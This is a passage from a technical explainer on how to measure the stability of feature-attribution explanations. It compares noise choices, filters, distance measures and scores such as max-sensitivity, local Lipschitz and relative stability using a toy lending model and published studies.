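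The radius matters just as much. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a stated radius, so a low value is good. Under the straight-line norm, the max-sensitivity of the gradient for our applicant is 0 at a radius of 0.005 and 1.41 at 0.01. Enlarging the radius can never lower the score, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. Since the gradient of a ReLU network's raw output is constant between creases, almost every input has some radius at which its score is 0. Readers therefore cannot interpret a score without its radius. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that their measure has no ideal value, and use it only to compare methods.

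Features also need a common scale. Researchers often divide each numerical feature by its standard deviation, so that noise of 0.05 means a twentieth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $30,000 for income and 14 years for age, that noise is $1,500 for income and about eight months for age. The lender has to judge whether these changes are equally small.

The same figure can also describe different amounts of noise. Uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.029, while Gaussian noise of 0.05 usually has one of 0.05. Agarwal and colleagues write their noise as N(x, 0.05), where 0.05 may be the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.22. Vascotto and colleagues state their noise level clearly but adjust it for each dataset so that at least 95 per cent of the copies keep their predicted class. They used 0.05 on the census data and 0.001 on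 a dataset about the ocean, so their stability scores for the two datasets are based on changes that differ fiftyfold in size.

When an input has many features, random noise varies little in overall length. If each value in the photograph gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly every copy lies at a straight-line distance of 19.4 from the original, to within 1 per cent. The tester therefore learns only about changes of about this size, however many copies she draws, and has to repeat the test with less noise to learn about smaller ones.

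The number of copies matters most when the score is a maximum. In the box with a radius of 0.006 around (0.51, 0.50), one random point in 72 lies across the diagonal. The tester misses the jump about half the time with 50 points and 6 per cent of the time with 200. Agarwal's team used 50 copies per case and Vascotto's used 100. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who searched for the worst change instead of sampling at random, allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute. A shorter search tends to find smaller changes, so this probably favoured LIME and SHAP.

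Computing time is a constraint. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that 50 altered copies of each of 100 images, with 200 steps of integrated gradients per copy, require a million passes through the network. The paper proposes measuring the visual noise in the original heatmap as a faster substitute. This may help to screen methods, but it doesn't compare heatmaps from different inputs. For example, the gradient (1, 0) contains no visual noise but still jumps at the diagonal.

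### Which altered inputs are still the same case

Testers often discard altered inputs that the model treats differently from the original, usually by keeping only those with the same predicted class. Agarwal and colleagues follow this rule but show its weakness with a small network trained to separate two groups of points. All the altered copies kept their class, but some had representations (the activations of the network's hidden units) far from the original's and close to those of the other class. The rule can also allow large changes in the output. If a lender approves everyone above 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.51 and 0.95 belong to the same class.

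Near a decision boundary, the filter removes the copies on the far side, whose explanations often differ most from the original's. The remaining copies are a one-sided sample, so the method may look more stable than it is. The tester should therefore report how many copies she discarded.

A stricter filter keeps only inputs with a similar output score. This removes the applicant at 0.95. But under the max function, the applicants at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) have the same score for different reasons, so the filter keeps this pair however strict it is. A tester who then counts the jump in the gradient as a fault of the explanation method overlooks a real change in what drives the score.

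Comparing internal representations could reveal such a change, but the result depends on the layer and the threshold. When a small network computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its internal values, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, are (0.50, 0.01) for one applicant and (0.51, −0.01) for the other. These are only 0.022 apart, so a filter would have to be very strict to separate the two applicants. It would also need access to the model's internals. Agarwal's team instead keep the same-class filter and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the representation.

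Later layers can also magnify a small difference. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, studied models that score an image on a list of concepts and then predict its label from those scores, which serve as the explanation. They applied ten types of corruption at five levels of severity. At the harshest level on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the internal representation from which the models compute the concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to that of the original image. The top concept changed in 82 to 91 per cent of the images, depending on the model, and accuracy fell from 70–75 per cent to 27–35 per cent. A filter that accepted a similarity of 0.7 would have kept many images for which the top concept or predicted label had changed.

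In one of their examples, a photograph of a cockatoo with some pixels missing, the activation of the leading concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. This drop is small in absolute terms but large relative to the activation's normal variation of about 0.00003. The model rescales the activation by that variation before making its prediction, so the label changed to "American egret".

The right filter also depends on why someone wants the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a person debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. A strict filter suits this purpose, because it avoids penalizing the method for following the model. Someone who wants to learn about the underlying phenomenon needs explanations that ignore erratic influences and remain stable even where the model is not, so a looser filter is better.

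### Generating inputs with similar scores

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues make the fullest case for filtering by output score in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025). They argue that the usual tests count inputs as similar if they look alike to people or are numerically close, even though the model may treat them differently. The tester may then blame the explanation method for a weakness of the model.

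They support this by adding noise to copies of a single image, apparently from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Converting the noise to standard deviations makes their figures easier to compare.

| Noise | Standard deviation | Copies misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to 0.05 | 0.029 | about 50% |
| Gaussian, 0.03 | 0.030 | similar |
| Uniform, up to 0.06 | 0.035 | 85% |
| Gaussian, 0.04 | 0.040 | about 97.5% |

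Raising the limit of the uniform noise from 0.05 to 0.06 increased the share of misclassified copies from about half to 85 per cent, although the copies still resembled the original. A standard noise setting can therefore fail badly, but this example does not show how often that happens, since the image may have been unusually close to a decision boundary.

Kiourti's team call x′ similar to x if it meets two conditions:

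|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

F_y is the model's score for the class it predicted for x, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The first condition limits the change in this score, and the second limits the straight-line distance between the inputs. Their stability score is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of inputs that meet both conditions, so a lower score means more stable explanations.

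One way to produce the perturbed images is to train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a competing network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the one image under test. Two extra terms in the generator's training objective favor images that preserve the predicted class and control the change in the score. Each image under test needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. Training the generators for a test on 100 X-rays would therefore take about five hours, before any explanations are produced.

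The main experiment compared well-trained models with models that had seen the training data only once or twice.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | about 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

Kiourti and colleagues ranked explanation methods by stability on a well-trained model and a badly trained one. With an existing measure based on nearby inputs, the ranking depended on the model. On CIFAR-10, for example, integrated gradients came last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. With the new measure, the ranking was the same for both models on all three datasets. They conclude that the new measure reflects the explanation method and not the quality of the model.

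The experiment shows that the older ranking depends on the model, but not that the new, constant ranking is right. The new measure uses the plain distance between explanations, and some methods return larger numbers than others, so a method with large scores could rank as unstable on every model for that reason alone. A correct ranking might also change between models, because one method could be more stable on a good model and another on a bad one.

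There are also reasons to doubt that the generated images represent the inputs that matter. The discriminator is given only one image, so it cannot learn how real X-rays differ from one another. A generator that imitated its training data perfectly would return the original every time, so the variation comes from the generator's imperfections and from the two extra terms. As printed, the score term penalizes the generator until the score has fallen by at least δ, whereas the definition allows a change of at most δ. The printed term therefore favours images that the model scores lower than the original. The reported images stay within δ, so the formula may contain a misprint.

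The limits are also loose. The method does not enforce ρ but relies on the copies to keep the generated images close, and image quality declines as the score gap widens. The example images use δ = 5, which can mean a large change in probability. If a model with two classes gives them raw scores of 8 and 2, the probability of the first class is 99.8 per cent. If the first score falls by 5, the probability falls to 73 per cent. It also falls to 73 per cent if the first score stays at 8 and the second rises to 7, but this counts as no change under the definition.

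The generated images can therefore help compare methods on inputs that a particular network scores about the same. To find out whether explanations will stay similar when the scanner or file format changes, a hospital would learn more from mild, realistic corruption, with a filter on the network's output.

### Starting points for images and tabular data

No standard settings exist. The choices below are reasonable starting points given the evidence so far.

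| Choice | Images | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Mild corruption of the sort that occurs in use, and separately a little pixel noise | Noise on numerical features and substitution of whole categories, and separately small moves towards real neighbours |
| Size | Several levels of severity or noise, with the norm and standard deviation stated | Several radii, scaled to each feature's spread and checked by someone who knows the data |
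| Copies per input | At least 50 after filtering for an average, and several hundred for a maximum | The same, with more if there are many categories |
| Filter | Same class and similar probabilities | Same class and similar output score |
| Report with the score | Accuracy under each change and the share of copies discarded | The share of copies discarded and a few altered records |

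## Turning changes in the explanation into a stability score

The tester runs the explanation method on each altered input and compares the result with the original explanation. To turn these comparisons into a stability score, she has to decide how to measure the difference between two explanations, whether to divide that difference by the size of the change to the input, and whether to report the largest result or the average. These decisions can reverse the ranking of the same explanation methods.

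### Comparing two explanations

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance, ‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖. It squares the change in each importance score, adds the squares and takes the square root, so 0 means the explanations are identical. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the scores, and is 1 if one explanation's scores are a positive multiple of the other's. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that the two explanations have in common.

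Suppose an explanation gives an applicant's income a score of 0.50, her savings 0.21, her debts 0.20, her age 0.06 and her years in the job 0.03. The table compares this explanation with four altered versions. The last two columns rank features by the absolute value of their scores.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubles | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
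| Savings and debts swap scores | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 |
| Income falls to 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |
| Income changes to −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.48 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 |

Only the Euclidean distance reflects the doubling, but it hardly reflects the swap, which replaces one of the applicant's two main reasons. In the last row, income goes from helping her application to hurting it, yet neither rank-based measure changes. Ranking the features by signed score would reveal the reversal, because the correlation would fall to 0.

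The best measure depends on how people use the explanation. If the bank sends rejected applicants their two main reasons, top-2 overlap captures the changes they will notice. An applicant who wants to estimate how much another 0.1 of savings would help needs the sizes of the scores, so Euclidean distance is more relevant to her. Rank correlation works badly for heatmaps, because most pixels have scores near zero and can swap ranks without any visible difference. It is also undefined when all the scores are equal.

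These four measures also treat a heatmap as a list of pixels. If its only bright pixel moves one place to the left, the cosine similarity falls to 0, just as it would if the pixel moved to the opposite corner. DFKI lists several measures designed for heatmaps, including earth mover's distance and structural similarity. Earth mover's distance measures how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one heatmap into the other, so a shift of one pixel counts as a small change.

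Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two heatmaps within many small windows and averages the results. Identical heatmaps score 1. Windows that are blank in both heatmaps count as identical, which can inflate the average. Suppose a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels is blank except for a bright square of 20 by 20 pixels, and the square moves to the other side of the image. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, about 96 per cent of the windows are blank both times, so the similarity is at least 0.96 even though the explanation now highlights a different part of the image.

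Measures can disagree on real heatmaps too. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared the heatmaps of three chest X-ray classifiers before and after a second phase of training, using 2,430 X-rays that all three classified correctly both times. One of their measures was overlap, the area that both heatmaps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. A pixel counted as highlighted if its score was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another measure was the ordinary correlation between the pixel scores. The table gives the results for LayerCAM, which builds heatmaps from a network's internal layers.

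| Network | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |

High values mean stable heatmaps on both measures, but the two rankings are exactly opposite, as they are for a second method, Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting changed the model, not the input, but the measures could also disagree when inputs are altered. A likely reason is that overlap depends only on the outline of the highlighted area. Two heatmaps that are both above 0.2 across most of the lungs overlap almost completely, even if their brightest spots are in different places.

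### Rescaling the scores first

Some methods return larger numbers than others, so testers who compare methods by Euclidean distance often rescale each explanation first. DFKI describes two ways to do this, and with either one, doubling every score doesn't count as a change. Min-max scaling maps the smallest score to 0 and the largest to 1. The other method divides the scores by the square root of their mean square, which makes outliers less of a problem.

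Rescaling can also create instability. Under the lending rule max(x₁, x₂), SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 returns (0.61, 0.39) for an applicant with income 0.52 and savings 0.48. For an applicant at (0.49, 0.51), it returns (0.44, 0.56), a distance of 0.24 from the first explanation. Min-max scaling turns the two explanations into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart, so SmoothGrad now jumps at the diagonal just as the gradient does. Dividing each explanation by the square root of its mean squared value instead gives a distance of 0.47 and keeps the change gradual. Min-max scaling has an extreme effect with only two features, but in a large heatmap one unusually bright pixel can still set the scale for all the others.

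### The largest ratio of explanation change to input change

A given change in the explanation is more worrying if the input hardly changed. Montavon and colleagues therefore divided the first change by the second and looked for the largest result over all pairs of inputs:

max ‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all x ≠ x′

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the importance scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs. A lower value means a more stable explanation. For the max function, SmoothGrad with noise of 0.1 has a value of about 8. The gradient's value is infinite because its importance scores change by a total of 2 across the diagonal, however close together the two inputs are. Because the search covers every possible input, a single jump in a network's gradient makes the value infinite, even if no real input comes near it.

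Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs, so they looked only at the neighbourhood of each input. The local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

where r is the radius. Again, low is good. For the applicant at (0.52, 0.48), the gradient is (1, 0). The tester tries (0.49, 0.51), which is 0.0424 away on the other side of the diagonal, and gets (0, 1). The explanation has changed by 1.414, so the ratio is 1.414 / 0.0424 = 33.

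Other neighbours give larger ratios. The diagonal is only 0.0283 from the applicant at its nearest point, and an input just beyond that point gives a ratio just under 1.414 / 0.0283 = 50. Such ratios can get arbitrarily close to 50 without reaching it, so the true value for a radius of 0.05 is 50. A tester who tries a limited number of neighbours will report a lower value. For SmoothGrad, the step to (0.49, 0.51) gives a ratio of 5.6, and no other input within the radius gives a noticeably larger one.

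The ratio becomes very large for inputs near a crease. Once the radius is large enough to cross the diagonal, the gradient's value is 2 divided by the gap between the applicant's income and savings. With a gap of 0.04 this is 50, and with a gap of 0.0002 it is 10,000. If applicants are spread evenly over all incomes and savings, the average value is infinite. A sample average therefore depends heavily on how close the closest applicant is to the diagonal, so the median is safer.

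### The first experiments with the local Lipschitz estimate

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the estimate to compare seven explanation methods. They searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose where to look next. They gave LIME and SHAP a shorter search than the other methods.

On standard tabular datasets, they explained random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients, so they could test only LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, for example, the search found a tiny change to one record that considerably altered its explanations.

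They tested all seven methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Ordinary random noise barely changed the network's predicted probability for an example digit, but it dramatically changed some of the explanations, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect on the output. The deliberate search found small changes to the input that significantly altered every method's explanations, LIME's most of all. Searching took so long on photographs that they tried only a few, including the bull mastiff, whose heatmap changed while the prediction stayed almost the same.

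Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that alter the input, such as LIME, are more prone to instability than gradient-based methods. Their experiments show that every method has bad cases, but they are weaker evidence about which method is worst. LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same input, and dividing even a small random difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a large ratio. The comparison also used the scores as each method returned them, which put methods that return larger numbers at a disadvantage.

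### The largest change and the average change

Yeh and colleagues kept the neighbourhood but dropped the division. Max-sensitivity is

max ‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

and a low value is good. For the gradient of our applicant at (0.52, 0.48), it is 1.414 at a radius of 0.05 and 0 at a radius of 0.02, which does not reach the diagonal. Yeh's team preferred this score because it stays finite as long as the importance scores do, however close the input is to a crease. Its weakness is that a sudden jump of 0.1 and a steady drift of 0.1 across the whole neighbourhood get the same result.

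Max-sensitivity can never exceed the radius times the local Lipschitz value. To prove this, take any neighbour x′ within the radius. L(x) is at least as large as the ratio for this neighbour, so

‖e(f, x) − e(f, x′)‖ ≤ L(x) × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L(x) × r

This is true of every neighbour, including the one whose explanation changes most. For our applicant the limit is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, and the actual value is 1.414. Max-sensitivity places no such limit on the Lipschitz value. If the explanation jumps by only 0.001 at a point extremely close to x, max-sensitivity may be tiny while the Lipschitz value is enormous.

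Both scores depend on the single worst neighbour, so a few isolated points can determine the result even if the explanation changes smoothly everywhere else, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* They describe an alternative from Bhatt and colleagues that averages the change in the explanation over randomly drawn neighbours, where lower is again better. An average is also easier to estimate, because the average over a random sample is unbiased, whereas the largest change in a sample is usually lower than the true maximum.

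The disadvantage of averaging is that rare jumps barely affect the result. About 16 per cent of a circle with a radius of 0.05 around our applicant lies across the diagonal, so the gradient's average change is 0.16 × 1.414 = 0.23. If only one neighbour in a thousand lay across it, the average would be 0.001, even though that neighbour's explanation would differ from the applicant's just as much.

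| Score at (0.52, 0.48) | Gradient, radius 0.05 | SmoothGrad, radius 0.05 | Gradient, radius 0.02 | SmoothGrad, radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz value | 50 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average change | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 |

SmoothGrad is more stable than the gradient on all three scores at a radius of 0.05, but less stable on all three at 0.02. A theorem by Yeh and colleagues helps to explain the result at 0.02. It states that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation over the noisy copies. Our applicant's gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0 at this radius, but about 15 per cent of her noisy copies lie within 0.02 of the diagonal, where it is 1.414. The average is 0.22, and SmoothGrad's 0.11 is within that limit. Smoothing makes explanations near the crease much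 more stable and those further away slightly less stable.

In Yeh's experiments, smoothing reduced the gradient's average max-sensitivity on handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23. For gradient times input on CIFAR-10, smoothing left the average unchanged at 1.15.

### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues had two objections to the earlier scores. Methods return numbers of different sizes, which makes plain changes hard to compare, and two similar inputs may lead to very different activity inside the model. Their relative stability scores therefore use the proportional change in the explanation, and divide it by a change in the input, the internal representation or the output. Relative input stability is

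max ‖(e(f, x) − e(f, x′)) / e(f, x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

where the outer maximum is over neighbours with the same predicted class. The divisions by e(f, x) and x are feature by feature, and ε is a small positive number that stops the final denominator from being zero. Relative representation stability replaces x and x′ in the denominator with the activations of the model's hidden units. Relative output stability uses the plain change in the model's raw output, so only its numerator is proportional. Despite the names, a low value means a stable explanation on all three.

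When our applicant moves from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.49, 0.51), the importance SmoothGrad gives to income falls by 27 per cent and the importance it gives to savings rises by 43 per cent. The length of this pair of changes is √(0.27² + 0.43²) = 0.51. Her income falls by 5.8 per cent and her savings rise by 6.3 per cent, which combine in the same way to 0.085. Suppose a small network computes the max function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its internal values x₂ and x₁ − x₂ go from (0.48, 0.04) to (0.51, −0.02), so the second changes by 150 per cent.

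| Version | Change in explanation | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 0.51 | 0.085 | 6.0 |
| Relative representation stability | 0.51 | 1.50 | 0.34 |
| Relative output stability | 0.51 | 0.01 | 51 |

The versions give results that differ by a factor of 150 for the same explanations, so a tester can compare methods within one version but not values across versions. The output version is especially erratic when the output hardly changes. If the applicant's two figures swapped, her score would stay at 0.52, and the tester would have to divide by ε. With ε set to one millionth, the result would be about 680,000.

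The plain gradient has no relative score here, because it gives savings an importance of 0 and the proportional change divides by that importance. Adding ε doesn't help, since it only prevents division by zero in the other division. Software can replace the zero with a small number, but then the result depends on that number. With 0.001 the importance of savings grows by a factor of 1,000, and with 0.000001 by a factor of a million.

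Scores near zero cause a milder form of the same problem. If the importance of age rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the proportional change is 9. If the importance of income falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the proportional change is only 0.5, although the applicant would care much more about the second change.

Agarwal's team also give an upper limit for relative input stability, calculated from relative representation stability and how fast the network's first layer can change. In the example above, their formula gives a limit of 0.37, far below the actual 6.0. The limit can fail because the proof treats feature-by-feature proportions as if they were proportions of a vector's total length, which can be very different. Their experiments on three datasets found no violations, so the formula may often work in practice.

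In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output versions, by an average of 12.7 per cent. Some of this advantage may come from the scores themselves, because averaging over noisy copies makes importance scores of exactly zero less common.

### Relative stability for explanations of uncertainty

Researchers have begun to use these scores for other kinds of explanation. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, applied relative input stability to uncertainty attributions, which measure how much each feature contributes to the model's uncertainty. They produced each uncertainty attribution by running a network many times on the same input, with some of its units randomly switched off. They computed a feature attribution for each run and recorded how much each feature's value varied across runs.

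They made 50 altered copies of each input and kept those for which the model was about as uncertain as it was for the original. The table gives average results for a dataset with 11 chemical measurements of wine. The last column compares uncertainty attributions from repeated runs on the same wine, where 1 means that the features came out in the same order every time.

| Underlying method | Relative input stability (low is good) | Rank correlation between runs (high is good) |
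|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.1 | 0.961 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.9 | 0.967 |
| Gradient times input | 26.2 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 0.128 |

SHAP had by far the best stability score, although it ranked the features in a practically random order each time. The researchers had expected SHAP and LIME to do badly, because the theory behind these uncertainty attributions does not cover methods that rely on random sampling. SHAP's uncertainty attributions were spread almost evenly over the 11 measurements, so few were close to zero, which probably kept the proportional changes small. This evenness cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME's attributions were almost as even and LIME had the worst score.

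Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme inputs caused the high averages, and concluded that the average is the wrong summary for this score. The most stable method also varied from wine to wine, and the average rank correlation between the method rankings for different wines was only 0.136.

On handwritten digits, nearly all the results were 0.000. The researchers suggest that the score may be insensitive when there are many features, or that the attributions really were that stable. A third possibility is that the zeros come from the formula, which divides by the proportional change in the input. Most of a digit image is black, and if the software codes black as 0, any noise in those pixels is an infinite proportional change. The score is then zero, or nearly zero if the software replaces the 0 with a small number, however much the explanation changes.

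### Do the scores rank methods alike?

In the largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied six stability scores to 17 explanation methods. They used several networks and datasets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects described by points on their surface). They compared only the rankings because they considered the raw values meaningless. The table gives some of the ranks for images, with 1 being the most stable. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines.

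| Method | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expected gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The scores in the continuity column are based on Montavon's idea, but they are computed by moving the image sideways in steps and taking a correlation instead of the largest ratio.

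On images, the rank correlation across all 17 methods, calculated from their published ranks, is 0.94 between the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, and above 0.99 between any two of the relative scores. But the local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability are almost uncorrelated (−0.04). Continuity has a slightly negative correlation with the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative input stability. Results for the other data are similar, except that the local Lipschitz estimate and relative input stability agree somewhat on point clouds, with a correlation of 0.42.

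The close agreement within each group is only limited reassurance, because the scores in a group are calculated in similar ways. Random noise added to a large image has nearly the same overall length each time, so the local Lipschitz estimate is roughly max-sensitivity divided by a constant. The three relative scores share the same numerator. The six scores therefore amount to only about three different measurements.

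The disagreement between the groups seems to come largely from importance scores near zero. Klein and colleagues also measured how far each method concentrates importance on a few pixels. The five methods that concentrate it most take five of the top six places on the local Lipschitz estimate, but places 11 to 15 on relative input stability. These methods give most pixels a score near zero, so their scores change little in absolute terms but a lot in proportion. For three-dimensional scans, layer-wise relevance propagation came first on the local Lipschitz estimate and last on all three relative scores.

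The study is a limited test of the scores because it used only five to ten altered copies per input, which is very few for estimating a maximum. But random error would not produce such a regular pattern. So when a paper reports only one stability score, the method it ranks as most stable may be the most stable only by that score's definition.

### Why no accepted threshold exists

A local Lipschitz estimate of 5.6 is not enough to tell whether an explanation is stable. If the lender starts reporting its scores from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the gradient becomes a hundred times as large, and so do its local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but the explanations are no less stable than before. Relative output stability falls, because the larger output is in its denominator. The local Lipschitz estimate therefore depends on the units of the output, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola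 call it unitless. All of these scores also depend on the radius.

Even with fixed units and a fixed radius, how much an explanation should change depends on the model and the method. For the linear lender 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, the local Lipschitz value is 0 for the gradient and 0.6 for gradient times input, and both describe the model correctly. The gradient would nevertheless fail the standard of Agarwal and colleagues, who write that the ratio should be close to 1. Zero isn't a sensible target either because, as Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that is the same for every input achieves the best possible max-sensitivity.

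Some formal definitions call an explanation stable if its local Lipschitz value is at most a threshold λ, which the user chooses. Subhash and colleagues warn that this limit also applies when a small input change alters the prediction, even though the explanation may then need to change.

Most researchers therefore use the scores only to compare methods on the same model, inputs and radius. The comparison is more useful if it includes a method of known quality, such as the one Agarwal's team added, which assigns importance at random. If a serious method scores no better than the random one, either the method or the score is flawed.

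An organization can also set a threshold based on its own decisions. A bank that sends applicants the main reason they were rejected could require that rounding their income to the nearest hundred dollars changes that reason for fewer than one applicant in a hundred. Another bank would learn little from this threshold, but the people who have to approve the system could understand it and argue about whether one in a hundred is acceptable.

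## Correcting for random variation and missed worst cases

Two errors can distort a stability score such as max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input is altered within a given radius. Methods that use random sampling, such as LIME and sampled SHAP values, can give different explanations for the same input, and this variation makes the score too high. But the score comes out too low if the tester tries only some of the inputs within the radius, because she will probably miss the one that changes the explanation most. The errors won't reliably cancel, since the first depends on how the method draws its samples and the second on how the tester searches.

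### The repeat-run baseline

To find out how much of a change is random, the tester runs the method several times on the same input. Suppose an explanation has 10 importance scores, and each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071 per score, and the two explanations typically lie 0.071 × √10 = 0.22 apart. This distance is the baseline for random variation between runs.

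Now she alters the input and measures a change of 0.25. Subtracting 0.22 would leave 0.03, but that is the wrong sum, because independent random differences add up in squares. The change due to the perturbation is about

√(0.25² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.11

so more than half of the measured distance disappears. The correction is valid for averages and not for single comparisons. About a quarter of all pairs of runs on the same unaltered input would differ by 0.25 or more, so a single measurement of 0.25 is no evidence that the perturbation did anything. The tester should average the squared distances over many runs before she subtracts.

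A maximum needs a different baseline because taking the largest distance picks out the copy with the most extreme noise. If she makes 50 altered copies and runs the method once on each, the largest of the 50 distances would typically be a little over 0.3 even if the perturbations had no effect. The fair baseline is the largest distance among 50 further runs on the original input.

Random variation most distorts scores that divide by the input change, such as the local Lipschitz estimate. A random difference of 0.22 between two explanations gives a ratio of 22 when the inputs are 0.01 apart and 220 when they are 0.001 apart.

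Averaging over 25 runs per input reduces the noise, lowering the baseline from 0.22 to 0.045, but takes 25 times as much computation. Using the same random seed for both inputs takes less. LIME then switches off the same components in each, so much of the randomness cancels. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but users who get a fresh random draw each time will see both kinds of variation, so the tester should also report the baseline.

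Explanations also vary with the method's settings, such as the number of altered copies that LIME generates. The DFKI catalogue has a separate measure for this, in which the tester explains one input under several settings and compares the results. The tester can also choose a setting by increasing it until the explanations stop changing. In a continuity test, the settings have to be the same for both inputs.

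### Which ranks survive a second run

Many users look only at the order of the features, and a distance of 0.22 does not tell them which ranks they can trust. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, address this without perturbing any input. They run a method 50 times on the same case and estimate the distribution of each feature's score over the runs. For two features with distributions p and q, the separation is

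d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher)

where "lower" and "higher" apply at each point. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which all pairs among the top k features have a separation of at least 0.9. A higher k is better.

If both features' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, their averages must differ by at least 0.13 to reach 0.9. At a gap of 0.13, about 3 per cent of runs put the two features in the wrong order.

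The team tested 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. The table shows how often each method's k was at least as high as the other's when the model was a random forest. Rows can add up to more than 100 per cent because ties count for both methods.

| Dataset | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
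| Mobile phones | 96% | 16% |

The results were similar for three other types of model. But SHAP was more stable in every comparison on the first two datasets because the sample was large enough to make its values practically identical in every run. The result therefore applies to one sample size, and giving LIME many more samples might narrow the gap. Fewer than 50 runs were usually enough to estimate the separation, although estimates from five runs were too high on the mobile phone data.

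k-stability can mislead someone who reports only the top features. Take an applicant whose average scores are 0.50 for income, 0.21 for savings, 0.20 for debts, 0.06 for age and 0.03 for years in the job, again with noise of 0.05. Income and savings are well separated, but savings and debts are not, so k is 2. Yet debts outrank savings in about 44 per cent of runs, so a bank that sends applicants their two main reasons would often send a different second reason after a rerun.

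Conti's team also describe a group version that avoids this problem by requiring every feature in the group to be well separated from every feature outside it. Here the top three features pass and the top two fail. With LIME on the churn data, the top six features also passed more often than the top four, in about 60 per cent of cases compared with about 30 per cent. A bank could use such a test to decide how many reasons to send.

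None of this measures continuity. The gradient jumps at creases in the model's function, but it is the same on every run, so it gets the highest possible k whenever its scores are all different. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a method returning the same arbitrary numbers every time would also get a perfect result.

### An index of average drift
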